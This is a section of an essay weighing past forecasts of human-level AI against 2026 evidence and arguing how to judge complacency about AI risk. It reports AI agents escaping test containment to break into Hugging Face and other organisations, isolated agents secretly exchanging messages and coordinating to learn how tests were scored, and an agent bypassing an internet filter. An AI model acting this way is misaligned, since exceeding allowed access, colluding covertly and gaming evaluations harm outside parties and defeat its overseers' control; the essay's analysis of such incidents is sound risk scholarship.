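| Hanson, early 2020s | About 2150, and not within thirty years | AI that matches most people in every intellectual domain |

In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, the interviewer asked Ng whether he foresaw sentient AI in 40 years. Ng answered that human-level AI would need very different algorithms, but didn't say whether 40 years was long enough to find them. He later spoke of "hundreds" and "thousands" of years, followed by "I don't know", when discussing whether AI would turn evil. He repeated the range to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017), this time about sentience. An AI system can break into a company's computers without being evil or sentient, so his range is little help in deciding when to start work, though he gave it as his reason for not starting.

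LeCun's estimates of how far away AGI is have shrunk by about as many years as have passed, so all three are consistent with expecting it in about 2040 all along. Castellanos (2017) reported the first in *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away*, NDTV's *Meta Scientist Yann LeCun Dismisses AI Threat To Humanity* reported the second, and Capacity's *Yann LeCun slams AGI hype, says human-level AI is years away* (2026) reported the third. His advice was also milder than Ng's. According to a commenter in the 2015 online discussion *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* (UFAI is "unfriendly AI"), LeCun thought people should talk about the danger but not act on it yet.

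Only Hanson showed how he got his number. From 2012 he asked AI researchers how far their own subfields had come in twenty years, as a share of the distance to human ability. Only about ten people answered. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) reports that they generally said less than 10%, and that only one had seen progress speed up. At 10% every twenty years, the remaining 90% would take 180 years. Hanson later gave 2150 as his median in *When will computers be smarter than humans?* and offered to bet that it wouldn't happen within thirty years.

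None of these forecast periods has ended, so nobody can score the forecasts yet. LeCun's "decades" last until 2037 at the earliest, and most of Hanson's thirty years remain. We can still compare the reasons behind the forecasts with what has happened so far.

### How far off it looks now

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks, mostly in software, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR later cut its values for recent models by up to a fifth. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in March 2026, so this time doubled eight times in three years.

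Hanson's estimate of 180 years depends on progress continuing at the same pace. If the distance covered doubled every five years instead, a field that had come 10% of the way by 2012 would finish in about 2029. If it doubled every twenty years, the field would finish in about 2078. So the forecast of a century or more rested almost entirely on ten researchers' impression that their work wasn't speeding up.

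Hanson may still have been right that AI would improve without big jumps. HyperAI's *AI may overtake human workers sooner than thought* (2026) describes an MIT study of thousands of tasks from across the American economy, which found AI getting better at them steadily rather than in surges. Hanson took smooth progress to mean a long wait. But METR's figures have also risen fairly smoothly, from minutes to two working days in three years.

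Long software tasks are only part of what people can do. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* includes among its evidence that AI still struggles to run a business, and gives four reasons why AGI could still be a long way off.

Forecasts of AGI still differ by decades. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of spring 2026, the median expert's date was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047. These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert thought that 80% likely, which puts the experts' chance of AGI by 2050 at about 40%. To count as AGI in the survey, a system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

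The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that puts the doubling time of METR's measure at about four months, expects advanced AI much earlier, as do several heads of AI companies. HyperAI reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted AI could surpass almost everyone at almost everything shortly after 2027. Fortune (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind put human-level AGI five to ten years away. LeCun, in a talk reported by Brown University (2026), called the idea that language models will reach that level "complete BS". All three have a financial stake in the answer, and LeCun's new company has raised over $1 billion to try a different method.

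Expert opinion has also swung with the news, and someone planning twenty years of work can't reschedule it with every swing. 80,000 Hours says that many experts grew sceptical during 2025 that advanced AI would arrive soon, then in early 2026 began to predict that AI would soon improve explosively. The programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) "slop" in October 2025 and "alien tools" two months later.

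It is still reasonable to expect AGI in 2050, but expecting it in 2150 is much harder to defend, because the median expert on a fairly cautious panel thinks it will probably arrive before 2100.

### Signs of trouble

Hanson told AI Impacts that he doubted any big AI problem would show no concrete signs until it was too late. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* he added that no existing system seemed "remotely inclined to mount a coup", but signs of such problems appeared four years later.

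In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks. The agents were supposed to stay inside the test, but they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test would be scored.

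Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations* (2026). Shapira also lists agents using a German wiki as a message board in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*.

These incidents count in Hanson's favour. The harm was limited and widely reported, and researchers now have real failures to study, as they do after car crashes.

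But he also expected a firm to notice quickly when its AI went wrong, like the taxi firm whose cars stopped turning up. The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Anthropic's incidents went back to April, three months before it disclosed them. A taxi firm finds out because its own passengers complain, but these agents damaged other companies.

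### What people did about them

Warnings are only useful if people act on them in time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company paused one kind of training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned training run on hold until the 28th. On 3 September it began to release GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model. On 20 September an agent in training got past a filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that the company then announced a much wider pause, which covered its most capable models whenever they used tools. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that OpenAI also shelved the public release of the next version of Astra because in internal tests it had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

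*Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) reported LeCun's claims that AI would always run in a data centre with an off switch, and that "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it". He was right about the off switch, since OpenAI did stop the affected training run. But OpenAI had already built the new model when it found the fault, and the agents had broken into another company before anyone switched them off.

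The American government acted faster in another case. Gilman recounts in *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl* that tests of Anthropic's Fable 5 revealed alarming skill at cyberattacks, and that three days after the model's release the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it. The department lifted the restrictions a couple of weeks later. This is the kind of response Hanson would hope for if Anthropic had fixed the problem by then, but a bad sign if officials had only lost interest.

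Gilman also reports that Stuart Russell said in conversation that the head of one AI company expects governments not to intervene until there is a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. That executive considers this the best case, because the alternative may be a larger, irreversible disaster. The order against Fable 5 suggests the executive is too pessimistic, though it did not last long.

Much of what followed was voluntary. Shapira's list of events up to early October includes Amodei's call to slow the most advanced AI, China's rejection of that call, a promise by the biggest companies to police themselves, and a federal investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic. In November, Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, wrote that superintelligence "is arriving" and that people could lose control of it. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that members of Congress responded by demanding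 action, and that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton thought Congress had "maybe a year" left.

Whether these responses are fast enough depends on when AGI arrives, which is disputed. If it arrives in 2050, the signs came 24 years before it, and even a remedy that takes twenty years could be ready. If Amodei is right, the signs came perhaps two years before it, and only a remedy already well advanced would help.

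### Whether the remedies are coming

LeCun compared worrying about the safety of human-level AI to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Nobody had built a turbojet then, and engineers later made them extremely reliable. His argument implies that safety work should start once there is a machine to work on. By 2026 AI systems had hacked into companies, so the same argument supported starting that work.

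LeCun could answer that researchers are studying the wrong machines. He thinks language models will never reach human level. If he is right, some of what researchers learn from them may not apply to the systems that do. Someone tracking an asteroid doesn't have this problem, because he knows which asteroid is coming.

Ng has argued that AI safety is already in good shape. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, he estimated the risk of extinction over a century by multiplying three probabilities. He put the chance that a leading AI picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity at under one in a thousand. He put the chance that other leading systems fail to spot it or raise the alarm at under one in a hundred, and gave the same figure for the chance that the AI gets the means to carry out its goal. The product is under one in ten million, the figure that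 Price took from aviation. Ng called the calculation hypothetical and some of his assumptions debatable.

His reason for the first number was that advanced systems already know that people want them to obey the law and do no harm. If OpenAI's agents knew this, it didn't stop them from breaking into a company. His reason for the second was that companies, universities and others are getting better at identifying AI's risks, but OpenAI took a week to trace an attack to its own agents. The incident doesn't refute his total, because breaking into a company is very far from killing everyone, but it weakens his reasons for two of the three numbers. The total is sensitive to those numbers. If all three chances were 10%, their product would be one in a thousand.

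Some people who once expected AI to become safer as it became more capable no longer do. Shapira, in *Is an AI Bubble Bursting?*, quotes Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, who no longer thinks that alignment "will just fall out". Shapira also cites a talk in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that companies can no longer just patch all the bugs. Hanson had assumed roughly the opposite in his 2022 essay, that people would mostly deal with AI's problems as they appeared. Neither Nadella's remark nor Altman's is a measurement, but both are somewhat more credible because the two men sell AI and had no obvious commercial reason to say this.

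Keeping watch has also become harder. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours with its current tasks, so Hanson's watchers have less reliable evidence now, when it matters most.

Some evidence suggests that early work was useful. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews recalls meeting Chris Olah at a conference in 2015, when Olah worked on AI at Google. Olah later more or less founded mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a neural network. Matthews thinks Olah and others did so much because they took the technology seriously early. Hanson could reply that Olah had actual networks to examine, the kind of detail Hanson wants people to wait for. No one knows how much later someone else would have founded the field.

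AI might yet do safety research itself, which would give people who waited a far better tool than anyone had in 2015. But Wang expects coming models to automate AI research in general, which would also make the hazard arrive sooner. Waiting for such a tool makes sense only if it speeds up safety work more than the rest of AI research.

### What people could have known

Advice to wait on AI should be judged by the evidence people had when they gave it. AI has advanced quickly since then, but that doesn't mean everyone who gave this advice was careless, because the outcome of a forecast doesn't show how carefully it was made. If the engineer gives the dam a one in ten chance of bursting and it bursts, his estimate may still have been exactly right.

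In 2015 there was not much. Matthews, then a journalist, wrote an article that year criticising the attention given to AI risk, and now says it is "extremely, extremely obvious" that he was wrong. He had assumed that if the danger were real, computer scientists would be issuing joint warnings and insurers would be preparing for it. That was a sensible thing to assume, since insurers lose money when they miss a risk. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, did not exist, and neither did OpenAI. (Matthews now works for a funder of AI safety work, so he is not a neutral judge.)

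Even before the transformer, there was reason to doubt Ng's figure of hundreds of years. AI Impacts lists seven surveys from 2009 to 2013 that asked when human-level AI would arrive. The median dates for a 50% chance all fall between 2035 and 2050, and those for a 10% chance between 2020 and 2028. A review by Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, found that most such surveys had questioned enthusiasts, people outside AI, or groups chosen by no objective rule. The exception was a survey of the hundred most cited living AI scientists, of whom 29 replied. A sceptic could fairly distrust these dates, but they gave no grounds for confidence that human-level AI was centuries away. Some people did change their minds at the time, including Karnofsky (2016), who helped to run Open Philanthropy and published an account of how his views on AI risk had changed.

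By 2019 there was better evidence, and Hanson mentioned some of it himself. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, seemed to have come far ahead of schedule. Hanson recalled an analysis that found it was on trend for the amount of computing power it used, and he took this to mean that AI had made no unusual leap. But the analysis also suggested that more computing power would make AI more capable, so anyone who expected companies to keep buying it had a reason to expect faster progress. Matthews reports that companies are on track to spend $650 to $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026.

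Hanson had a personal reason for caution. In 1983 he read about impressive new AI programs, decided that human-level AI must be close, and quit graduate school to work on it. He was wrong, and he has since seen similar demonstrations in every decade.

In 2022 even specialists underestimated how fast AI would progress. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that AI researchers surveyed that year thought AI would not write simple Python code until about 2027, but it could arguably do so in 2023. When the survey was repeated in 2023, the median date for AI that outperforms people at every task was 13 years earlier. Researchers have sometimes overestimated progress as well. In 2016 they gave even odds that AI would handle telephone banking as well as a person by 2022. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, which graded their forecasts, still counted that as unmet.

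Suppose that in 2015 a sceptic gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2045. He also thought there was a 70% chance that machines would be doing some two-day programming jobs by 2026 if human-level AI was coming by 2045, and a 10% chance if it wasn't. When he sees machines doing such jobs, he should raise his estimate of human-level AI by 2045 from 10% to 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.09), or about 44%.

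Hanson would dispute the second of those chances, because he thinks booms produce impressive programs whether or not human-level AI is near. If that chance is 50% instead of 10%, the sceptic's estimate should rise only from 10% to about 13%. How far the sceptic should move therefore depends heavily on whether the 2020s have been like earlier booms. One difference is that customers are paying. Matthews notes that two forecasters whose predictions for 2025 were otherwise very accurate greatly underestimated how much AI companies would earn.

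Hanson said it would be time to worry about AI displacing people once a large share of the world's payments for work went to AI. Even if all of this year's spending on AI infrastructure counted toward that share, it would be under 1% of world output. By his test it is still too early to worry, but he also said the share was rising very slowly, which is no longer true.

Hanson, LeCun and Ng have changed their minds only partly or not at all. Hanson's median estimate was still 2150 even after the language model GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E had appeared. LeCun now gives somewhat earlier dates, but he still thinks, as he did in 2023, that researchers lack some essential idea. In *Existential Risk?* (June 2023), Ng promised to keep an open mind, talk to people who feared extinction and report back. By the time of his statement to the Senate, he had spoken to many of them and still saw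 no plausible path to extinction.

Ng's argument had changed, though. In 2015 he argued for waiting because the danger was too far off to work on. In the Senate statement he said it was vanishingly unlikely, which is a reason never to start. He did ask the government to pay for studies of how an AI catastrophe might happen, step by step, and Hanson had asked for a system to track how close AI was getting. Both requests came before the break-ins of 2026.

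## What a fair standard of rationality can condemn

Hanson, LeCun and Ng had thought about AI for many years before they said that its dangers could wait, while many people who agree with them have thought about the question for only a few minutes. We can expect more care from those three, but even a busy person needs some reason for his view. Under a fair standard, we judge how people reached their views, given the information, time and abilities they had, and we apply the same test whether or not they worry about AI.

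### How people reach their views

Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, used the phrase "bounded rationality" for the way people with limited time and brainpower make decisions. He thought they often do well to take the first option that is good enough. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, give the example of someone who wants to win at least $5 and has seven gambles to choose from. He takes the second without looking at the other five, because it pays at least $5.50. One of the others might pay more, but he has met his goal without the effort of checking them.

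Lieder and Griffiths turn this idea into a formula:

worth of a method = expected value of the decision it leads to − cost of the time and effort it takes

The best method for a person is the one with the highest worth, given what he knows, among those he can use. Suppose the man below the dam wants to know whether it is safe, and a correct answer is worth 100 hours of his time. He could study hydrology for 500 hours and have a 95% chance of being right, or spend six minutes asking a neighbour who works for the water company and have an 85% chance. Studying is worth 95 − 500 = −405 hours, and asking is worth 85 − 0.1 = 84.9 hours. He should ask the neighbour, even though studying is more likely to give him the right answer.

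Lieder and Griffiths offer this as a way to model the mind, and say they did not design it as a new standard for judging people. The philosopher David Thorstad does want such a standard. His *Inquiry Under Bounds* (2024) starts from Simon's proposal that we should spend less time asking what people ought to believe and more asking how they ought to find out. In The Brains Blog's *Inquiry under bounds (Part 3)*, he argues that an inquiry is right if it does more good than any alternative, and rational if the person also conducts it for the reasons that make it right. He thinks we should judge this by all the evidence the person has, which may differ from both the facts and what the person believes.

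A man isn't irrational for trusting a dam that later bursts if all his evidence suggested that it was sound. But sincerely feeling safe doesn't excuse a man who read the engineer's warning and put it out of his mind. A man who would ignore a distant flood whatever its odds is also irrational, even when the odds are low enough to justify ignoring it, because he isn't ignoring it for that reason.

Thorstad also applies his standard to people who worry about distant hazards. When he joined the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford in 2020, he met young longtermists, who put improving the very long-run future first. They deeply regretted time spent on anything else, and justified business-class flights as a way to get more thinking done. Some argued that even the choice of breakfast should depend on its effects on the distant future. He thinks they overestimated both the risks and the importance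 of working on them. He may be wrong about the risks, but it is fair to ask how worried people reached their views, because someone who worries about AI because his friends do has reached his view in much the same way as someone who dismisses the risk because his friends do.

A standard that allows for effort could excuse everyone, because any lapse looks sensible if we suppose that avoiding it would have been hard enough. We therefore need a rough estimate of the actual effort. Lack of time is a good excuse for not knowing how researchers look for dangerous behaviour inside a neural network, since that takes years to learn. But it is a poor excuse for someone who has told friends that powerful AI is centuries away without checking when experts expect it, because that takes only a few minutes to look up.

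### When the excuse is good and the view is still wrong

A critic could accept all this and reply that a distortion is still a distortion when nobody is to blame for it. Thorstad has moved towards this position himself. In his dissertation, also called *Inquiry Under Bounds*, Thorstad (2020) argued that when people break the rules of logic or probability, it is often better to blame the rules than the people. In *Inquiry under bounds (Part 5)* (2024), on The Brains Blog, he instead blamed "attitudes rather than agents". He now thinks that people could have avoided many irrational attitudes only by spending more effort than it was worth.

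Thorstad thinks we have to judge an inquiry and the belief it produces separately. Simon seems to have disagreed. According to Jeremy Shipley in Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, a set of philosophers' comments on Thorstad's book, Thorstad reads Simon as holding that a belief is rational whenever a rational inquiry produced it.

The man with Pigou's bad telescope gives a thousand distant deaths the weight of four hundred. If he could correct this only by reading about floods for a month, and he had better things to do, there might be nothing wrong with his figure on the view Shipley describes. On Thorstad's view, the figure would be too low, but the man would have done nothing wrong.

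Thorstad's answer is better, because other people may rely on the figure. Someone whose watch stops overnight is not at fault for missing his train, but he shouldn't lend the watch to a friend. Similarly, a council that asks residents how much a distant flood matters to them should not simply adopt their figure of four hundred. It may be able to correct the figure cheaply, for instance by sending everyone a one-page description of what a flood would do.

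This reply works best where a judgment can be checked against a correct answer. The man says that a later death is as bad as an earlier one, so by his own account a thousand later deaths should count as a thousand. Questions about odds and dates also have correct answers, even if nobody knows them yet. It is much harder to say how much fear a flood in twenty years deserves, so a critic who calls somebody's fear too weak has to say what the right amount would be, and why.

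Thorstad's standard may also be too strict to be fair. In the same symposium, the philosopher Z Quanbeck points out that if a rational inquiry is one that does the most good, almost nobody inquires rationally. People who read about celebrities, for example, could be reading about how to help others. Thorstad replies that rationality may come in degrees, so a person whose inquiries do a fair amount of good is fairly rational. That is enough for judging complacency, because we only need to ask whether someone thought about AI well enough for a person in his position.

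### Why low concern proves little

*The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics* (Gigerenzer, 2018) defines a bias as a systematic gap between people's average judgement and a true value or norm. Gigerenzer, a psychologist, thinks his colleagues find such gaps too readily, often mistaking random error, or no error at all, for a flaw in human thinking. He calls this tendency the "bias bias". If the dam has a 10% chance of bursting, and half the town thinks it is 5% and the other half 15%, the town is not biased, because its average estimate is correct even though everybody is wrong. A researcher who interviewed only the first half would report that people underestimate the danger.

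People can also gain from finding biases. In 1994 a jury in Alaska awarded $5.3 billion to fishermen and others harmed by the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. Exxon then quietly paid for research on the failings of jurors and cited it in its appeal. Gigerenzer complains in *The rationality wars* that researchers who study biases took over Simon's phrase "bounded rationality" and used it to mean irrationality.

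Low concern is poor evidence of bias because many people have other reasons for it. Suppose that 100 people live below the dam and 80 of them are unconcerned. Twenty are unconcerned only because the flood feels far away, while the other 60 have considered the reasons and decided that the dam can wait. An outsider who calls all 80 biased is wrong about 60 of them.

Suppose he now tells all 80 that the repair takes eighteen years. Of the 20 for whom the flood merely feels distant, 16 remain unconcerned. So do 12 of the 60 with reasons, because they think the dam is sound. That leaves 28 people, of whom 16, or 57%, are unconcerned because of how distant the flood feels. The question has told him a good deal about the group, but he still can't safely accuse any one person. (Gigerenzer recommends counting people in this way instead of multiplying probabilities. After a two-hour course in the method,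 the share of problems that college students solved correctly rose from 10% to 90%, and it was still 90% three months later. This also tells against the idea that such errors are incurable.)

Preference reversals seem like better evidence of bias because people contradict themselves, but *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, by Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, found little sign that such contradictions leave people worse off. The paper's largest literature search covered a kind of reversal that involves no delay. For example, a man prefers lottery ticket A to ticket B, yet values A at $3 and B at $5. A trader could sell him B for $5, swap it for A, and buy A back for $3, leaving him $2 poorer. Of the 1,036 articles the search found, only four tested whether people lose money through reversals like this. In one of them, a third of the choices were reversals at first, but fewer than 5% were after nine rounds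 of such trades.

Planning a precaution for next year and then putting it off is a different kind of reversal, an inconsistency over time. Arkes and colleagues cite a study of such inconsistency by Berg, Eckel and Johnson, who gave more than 800 people 72 problems. Those who chose inconsistently earned more on average, even after the researchers adjusted for income, schooling and attitude to risk. One experiment can't establish that inconsistency is beneficial, and Arkes and colleagues warn that a lack of evidence that it is harmful doesn't show that it is harmless.

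These findings are less reassuring about catastrophes. People in the lottery experiments stopped reversing their choices because they lost a few dollars and then had another turn. A town that puts off repairs may learn nothing until a flood, and extinction would leave no one to learn from the mistake.

Some reversals are consistent once we know the rule behind them. Arkes and colleagues borrow an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A dinner guest takes an apple if there are two left in the basket but takes nothing if there is only one, because he follows a rule against taking the last one. Similarly, a council could plan each spring to reinforce the dam the next year unless the hospital has an epidemic, and then postpone the work every year because an epidemic comes each winter. After ten such winters, though, the council ought to expect another epidemic the next winter.

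Consistency also doesn't prove that someone is thinking well. Arkes and colleagues point out that a person who is 99% sure that HIV does not cause AIDS, and 1% sure that it does, is consistent. The South African government delayed treatment because of a similar belief, and an estimated 330,000 people died as a result. In a survey of 125 academics, nearly all economists, the consistency of their beliefs about prostate cancer screening did not correlate with the accuracy of those beliefs.

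How competent people seem depends on whether researchers look for consistency or accuracy, as Kenneth Hammond argued in work discussed in Dunwoody's *Theories of truth as assessment criteria in judgment and decision making* (2009). Gigerenzer and his colleagues prefer to measure accuracy and success in the world. That works for lotteries and medical tests, but nobody can yet score people's judgements about an AI catastrophe, and waiting for the result would defeat the purpose. We can still check for consistency by asking whether a person's concern changes when their own reasons imply that it should.

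### Six tests

Someone who is unconcerned about a hazard because it is distant should become more concerned as the expected date gets closer. Suppose a woman ignores AI because she thinks anything dangerous is fifty years off, and over the next few years her reading brings that estimate down to fifteen. If she is no more concerned than before, either distance was not her reason or she has since found another, which she should be able to name. Passing this test proves less than failing it, because fear rises as a danger approaches whether or not there is more reason to act. A worried person also fails the test if his expected date slips from 2030 to 2045 and he stays just as frightened.

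Another test is whether the person treats equally distant hazards alike. Suppose a man of forty ignores the risk from AI because, he says, nobody can think as far ahead as 2050. He also pays into a pension that he will start drawing in 2051, but that comparison is a little unfair, because he knows how to save for old age and has no idea how to make AI safe. Rising seas are a fairer comparison, because he can do very little about them alone either. If he campaigns about the sea level in 2050, the date can't be why he ignores AI. He may reply that scientists agree much more about the sea than about AI, which is a respectable reason, but it concerns probability rather than distance.

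People should also count the same uncertainty only once. A sceptic hears that a disaster has a 20% chance of happening. He halves that because people who study disasters tend to exaggerate them, then divides by ten because the whole subject is speculative, leaving 1%. He needs a reason for the second reduction that he hadn't already used for the first. Worried people make the opposite mistake when they read the same engineer's warning in three newspapers and become more alarmed each time.

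A fair standard can also condemn ignoring lead time, which Russell's asteroid illustrated. Suppose the town expects the dam to become dangerous in 2046, and a new one takes fourteen years to plan and build. The last safe year to start is 2032. Anyone who has thought about this will have some such year in mind, even if he isn't sure of it, so a man who says only that 2046 is a long way off hasn't thought about it. But people who want to start in 2026 have to justify starting six years early, perhaps by explaining that such projects often run late.

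A person who expects someone to solve a problem later should have a reason to expect it, and somebody should be working on the solution. A rusting footbridge can wait if the council repaints its bridges every five years and has set aside money for the next round. A cracked drain under a lane that no department admits to owning is different, because the speaker couldn't say who will repair it, even though "somebody will see to it" sounds just as sensible there.

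The last test is whether the effort a person saves goes to something better. A teacher might stop campaigning about AI, saying that other people's needs matter more. If she then spends her Saturdays helping children who can't read, her actions fit that reason. If she spends them watching television, she may be entitled to the rest, but other people's needs were not her reason for stopping. Freedom from worry can also be the better thing, because someone who loses sleep over a danger they can't affect gains from thinking about it less, and nobody is worse off.

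Nobody has to pass all six tests. Someone with good reason to think a danger isn't real doesn't need to plan for it or find out who is working on it. A person can also pass every test and still be wrong because his information was poor.

### Six things people say about AI

The table applies the tests to six common statements. A person might make any of them for good or bad reasons.

| What people say | Reasonable if | A mistake if | How to tell |
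|---|---|---|---|
| "It is decades away, so I ignore it" | The remedy would take far less time than that, and an early arrival is very unlikely | The date is only the middle of a wide range, or the remedy is slow | Ask how likely he thinks it is within ten years, and how long the remedy would take |
| "We will solve it when we get there" | There will be a clear warning and better tools, and people are already preparing to use them | Nobody is preparing, or the first failure could be the last | Ask who is preparing, and what would make them start |
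| "There is nothing I can do" | He has looked and found nothing useful, or looking would cost more than it is likely to achieve | His job, money or influence could make a difference, and he never checked | Offer him something cheap that would help, and see whether he does it |
| "Present harms need the money more" | The next sum of money would do more good there, and will get there | He is comparing whole causes instead of the next sum, or the money goes elsewhere | Ask what happened to the money |
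| "Nobody can know, so it is probably fine" | Similar hazards have mostly been harmless, and he can say which ones he means | His only evidence is that nobody knows | Ask why "so it is probably fatal" wouldn't follow equally well |
| "I would care if it were next year, though the odds are the same" | The work can wait without loss, or he has considered giving later deaths less weight and accepts what follows | The work can't wait, and he thinks that later deaths matter just as much | Suppose that only money spent this year could prevent either disaster, and ask him again |

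"Decades away" usually means a range of dates. Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance of dangerous AI by 2050, which is 24 years away. If he thinks it is equally likely to arrive in any year, given that it hasn't arrived already, he should put the chance of it arriving within ten years at about 25%. That is too high to ignore if the remedy takes ten years to prepare. He could answer, with Hanson, that progress is gradual and the early years are much safer than the later ones. That would be a good answer if he had evidence for it, but it relies on a claim about how AI develops as well as on the date.

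Saying "there is nothing I can do" explains why a person doesn't act, and perhaps why he doesn't worry, but it is no reason to think the danger is small. People often conclude that it is small anyway, since it is uncomfortable to believe in a danger and do nothing about it. We can check for this by asking him how likely the danger is, separately from whether he can do anything about it. If his estimate falls whenever he feels helpless and rises when someone shows him a way to help, his feelings about acting are affecting his forecast.

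In the last statement, the speaker comes closest to admitting that distance alone makes the difference, but even this may not be irrational, because "care" could refer to a feeling. If he would pay the same to prevent either disaster and would only worry more about the nearer one, none of his decisions needs correcting.

Suppose instead that he would pay ten times as much to prevent deaths now as to prevent the same number in twenty years, even though only money spent this year could help in either case. That amounts to discounting at about 12% a year, so one death now counts for as much as a hundred deaths in forty years. If he finds this absurd, he has discovered a mistake by his own standards. If he accepts it and applies the same rate to everything else, a standard of rationality gives little further reason to criticize him. Most philosophers would still tell him that he was wrong, but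 their criticism would be moral, since he might be treating later people unjustly without being confused about what he is doing.

Worried people also make claims that need the same scrutiny. "It could happen any day, so nothing else matters" is reasonable only if the next hour of work on AI would do more good than an hour of anything else. Someone who says "the experts are frightened, so we should be too" ought to know how many experts are frightened and whether they reached their conclusions independently. "There is no time to check whether this will work" could be true in a last-minute emergency, but people have said it about some dangers for decades.

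### How the role changes the verdict

The same low concern can be excusable in one person and a failure in another, because they differ in what they could find out and do about the hazard. Suppose studying the dam properly takes ten hours and has a one in five chance of changing a person's mind for the better, and the right decision would save two more lives than the wrong one. The value of the ten hours then depends on how likely the person's opinion is to determine the decision.

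| Who studies the dam | Chance that this person's opinion decides | Lives saved on average by ten hours of study | Hours of study for each life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A voter | 1 in 10,000 | 0.00004 | 250,000 |
| A councillor | 1 in 5 | 0.08 | 125 |
| The owner of the dam | Certain | 0.4 | 25 |

The voter would have to study full time for about 125 years to save one life, while the councillor would need about three weeks. The voter does nothing wrong by leaving the dam to other people and taking his opinion from someone who has looked into it.

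The stakes with AI are so large that this excuse is weaker than it looks. Suppose that electing the right government would lower the chance of human extinction by one in a thousand, saving 8 million lives on average. Even if a single vote has only a one in a hundred million chance of deciding the election, ten hours of study would save 0.016 lives on average, or one life for every 625 hours, which would be an excellent use of a citizen's time. But a government that promised to deal with AI might not do so, or might do it badly. If its policy has only a one in a hundred chance of working, the figure returns to 62,500 hours per life, or about 31 working years. The voter's excuse therefore depends on how much he thinks politics can achieve, and reasonable people disagree widely about that.

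People can be excused for thinking little about AI, but not for confidently announcing that there is nothing to worry about. In the *Syndicate* symposium, the philosopher Alexandra Peláez observes that looking into a conspiracy theory may be a waste of time, but that people who do it can still do it well or badly. Doing it well means checking sources and weighing the evidence against their own view. A citizen is similarly free to ignore the question of AI, but if he tells his neighbours the answer, they can fairly ask how he reached it.

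Millions of people can each be excused for ignoring a danger and still produce a bad result together. If voters never mention the danger from AI, politicians have less reason to spend money on it, even if every voter has used his own time sensibly. Criticising individual voters won't help much. To try to avoid this result, a town can pay somebody to think about the danger on everyone's behalf.

Suppose a government appoints an official to plan for accidents with advanced AI. She can't say she had no time to study the question, because studying it is her job, and she may be able to demand test results that the public never sees. She doesn't have to feel worried, because having a plan matters more than worrying. We should judge her by whether she has estimated how soon the danger could come and how long the remedies would take, and whether she has decided what sign would make her act.

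Someone responsible for helping to prepare for a hazard fails a fair standard of rationality if she says "it is decades away, so I ignore it", even if she turns out to be right about the date. Engineers build flood defences for a flood that has only a 1% chance of coming in any year, and she should likewise plan for an early arrival that she thinks unlikely. "We will solve it when we get there" is no better, since others are counting on her to prepare.

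If parliament gave her four staff and no power to inspect anything, we can't fairly blame her for failing to inspect, because she couldn't have done it. We can still blame her if she didn't tell parliament that four people were too few. Her colleague in charge of food safety has no duty to plan for AI, so his low concern about it is much like any other citizen's.

A company that develops advanced AI has the weakest excuses, because it knows the most about its own systems and could stop making the danger worse. Its actions also partly determine when the danger arrives. When it predicts dangerous AI in 2050, it is partly describing its own plans, whereas a citizen who gives the same date is forecasting what other people will do. The company should therefore be able to explain how its plans fit that date.

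The defence from opportunity cost also changes when someone creates the hazard. A council that leaves a wall alone can point to the hospital it funded instead, but a man who builds a dam above a town can't use that defence, because he is putting the residents in danger himself. He could point to the dam's benefits, such as cheap electricity, but he would need to show that they were worth the risk to people who hadn't agreed to it.

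A developer who plans to fix problems as they appear needs to know how quickly it would notice them. A week, which is how long OpenAI took with the Hugging Face attack, may be quick enough for a break-in, but not for a system that could do permanent damage in a day. A developer also makes money as long as it believes the danger is remote, which is a good reason to have outsiders check the evidence.

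Developers often reply that if they stopped, their rivals would build the same thing anyway. This puts them in something like the voter's position, since one company's restraint might change very little. The argument has some force against a demand to leave the industry, but almost none against a demand to keep test systems properly contained, because no rival can do that for them. A company that relies on this argument should be able to say which rivals it means, how far behind they are, and what it would lose by being cautious.

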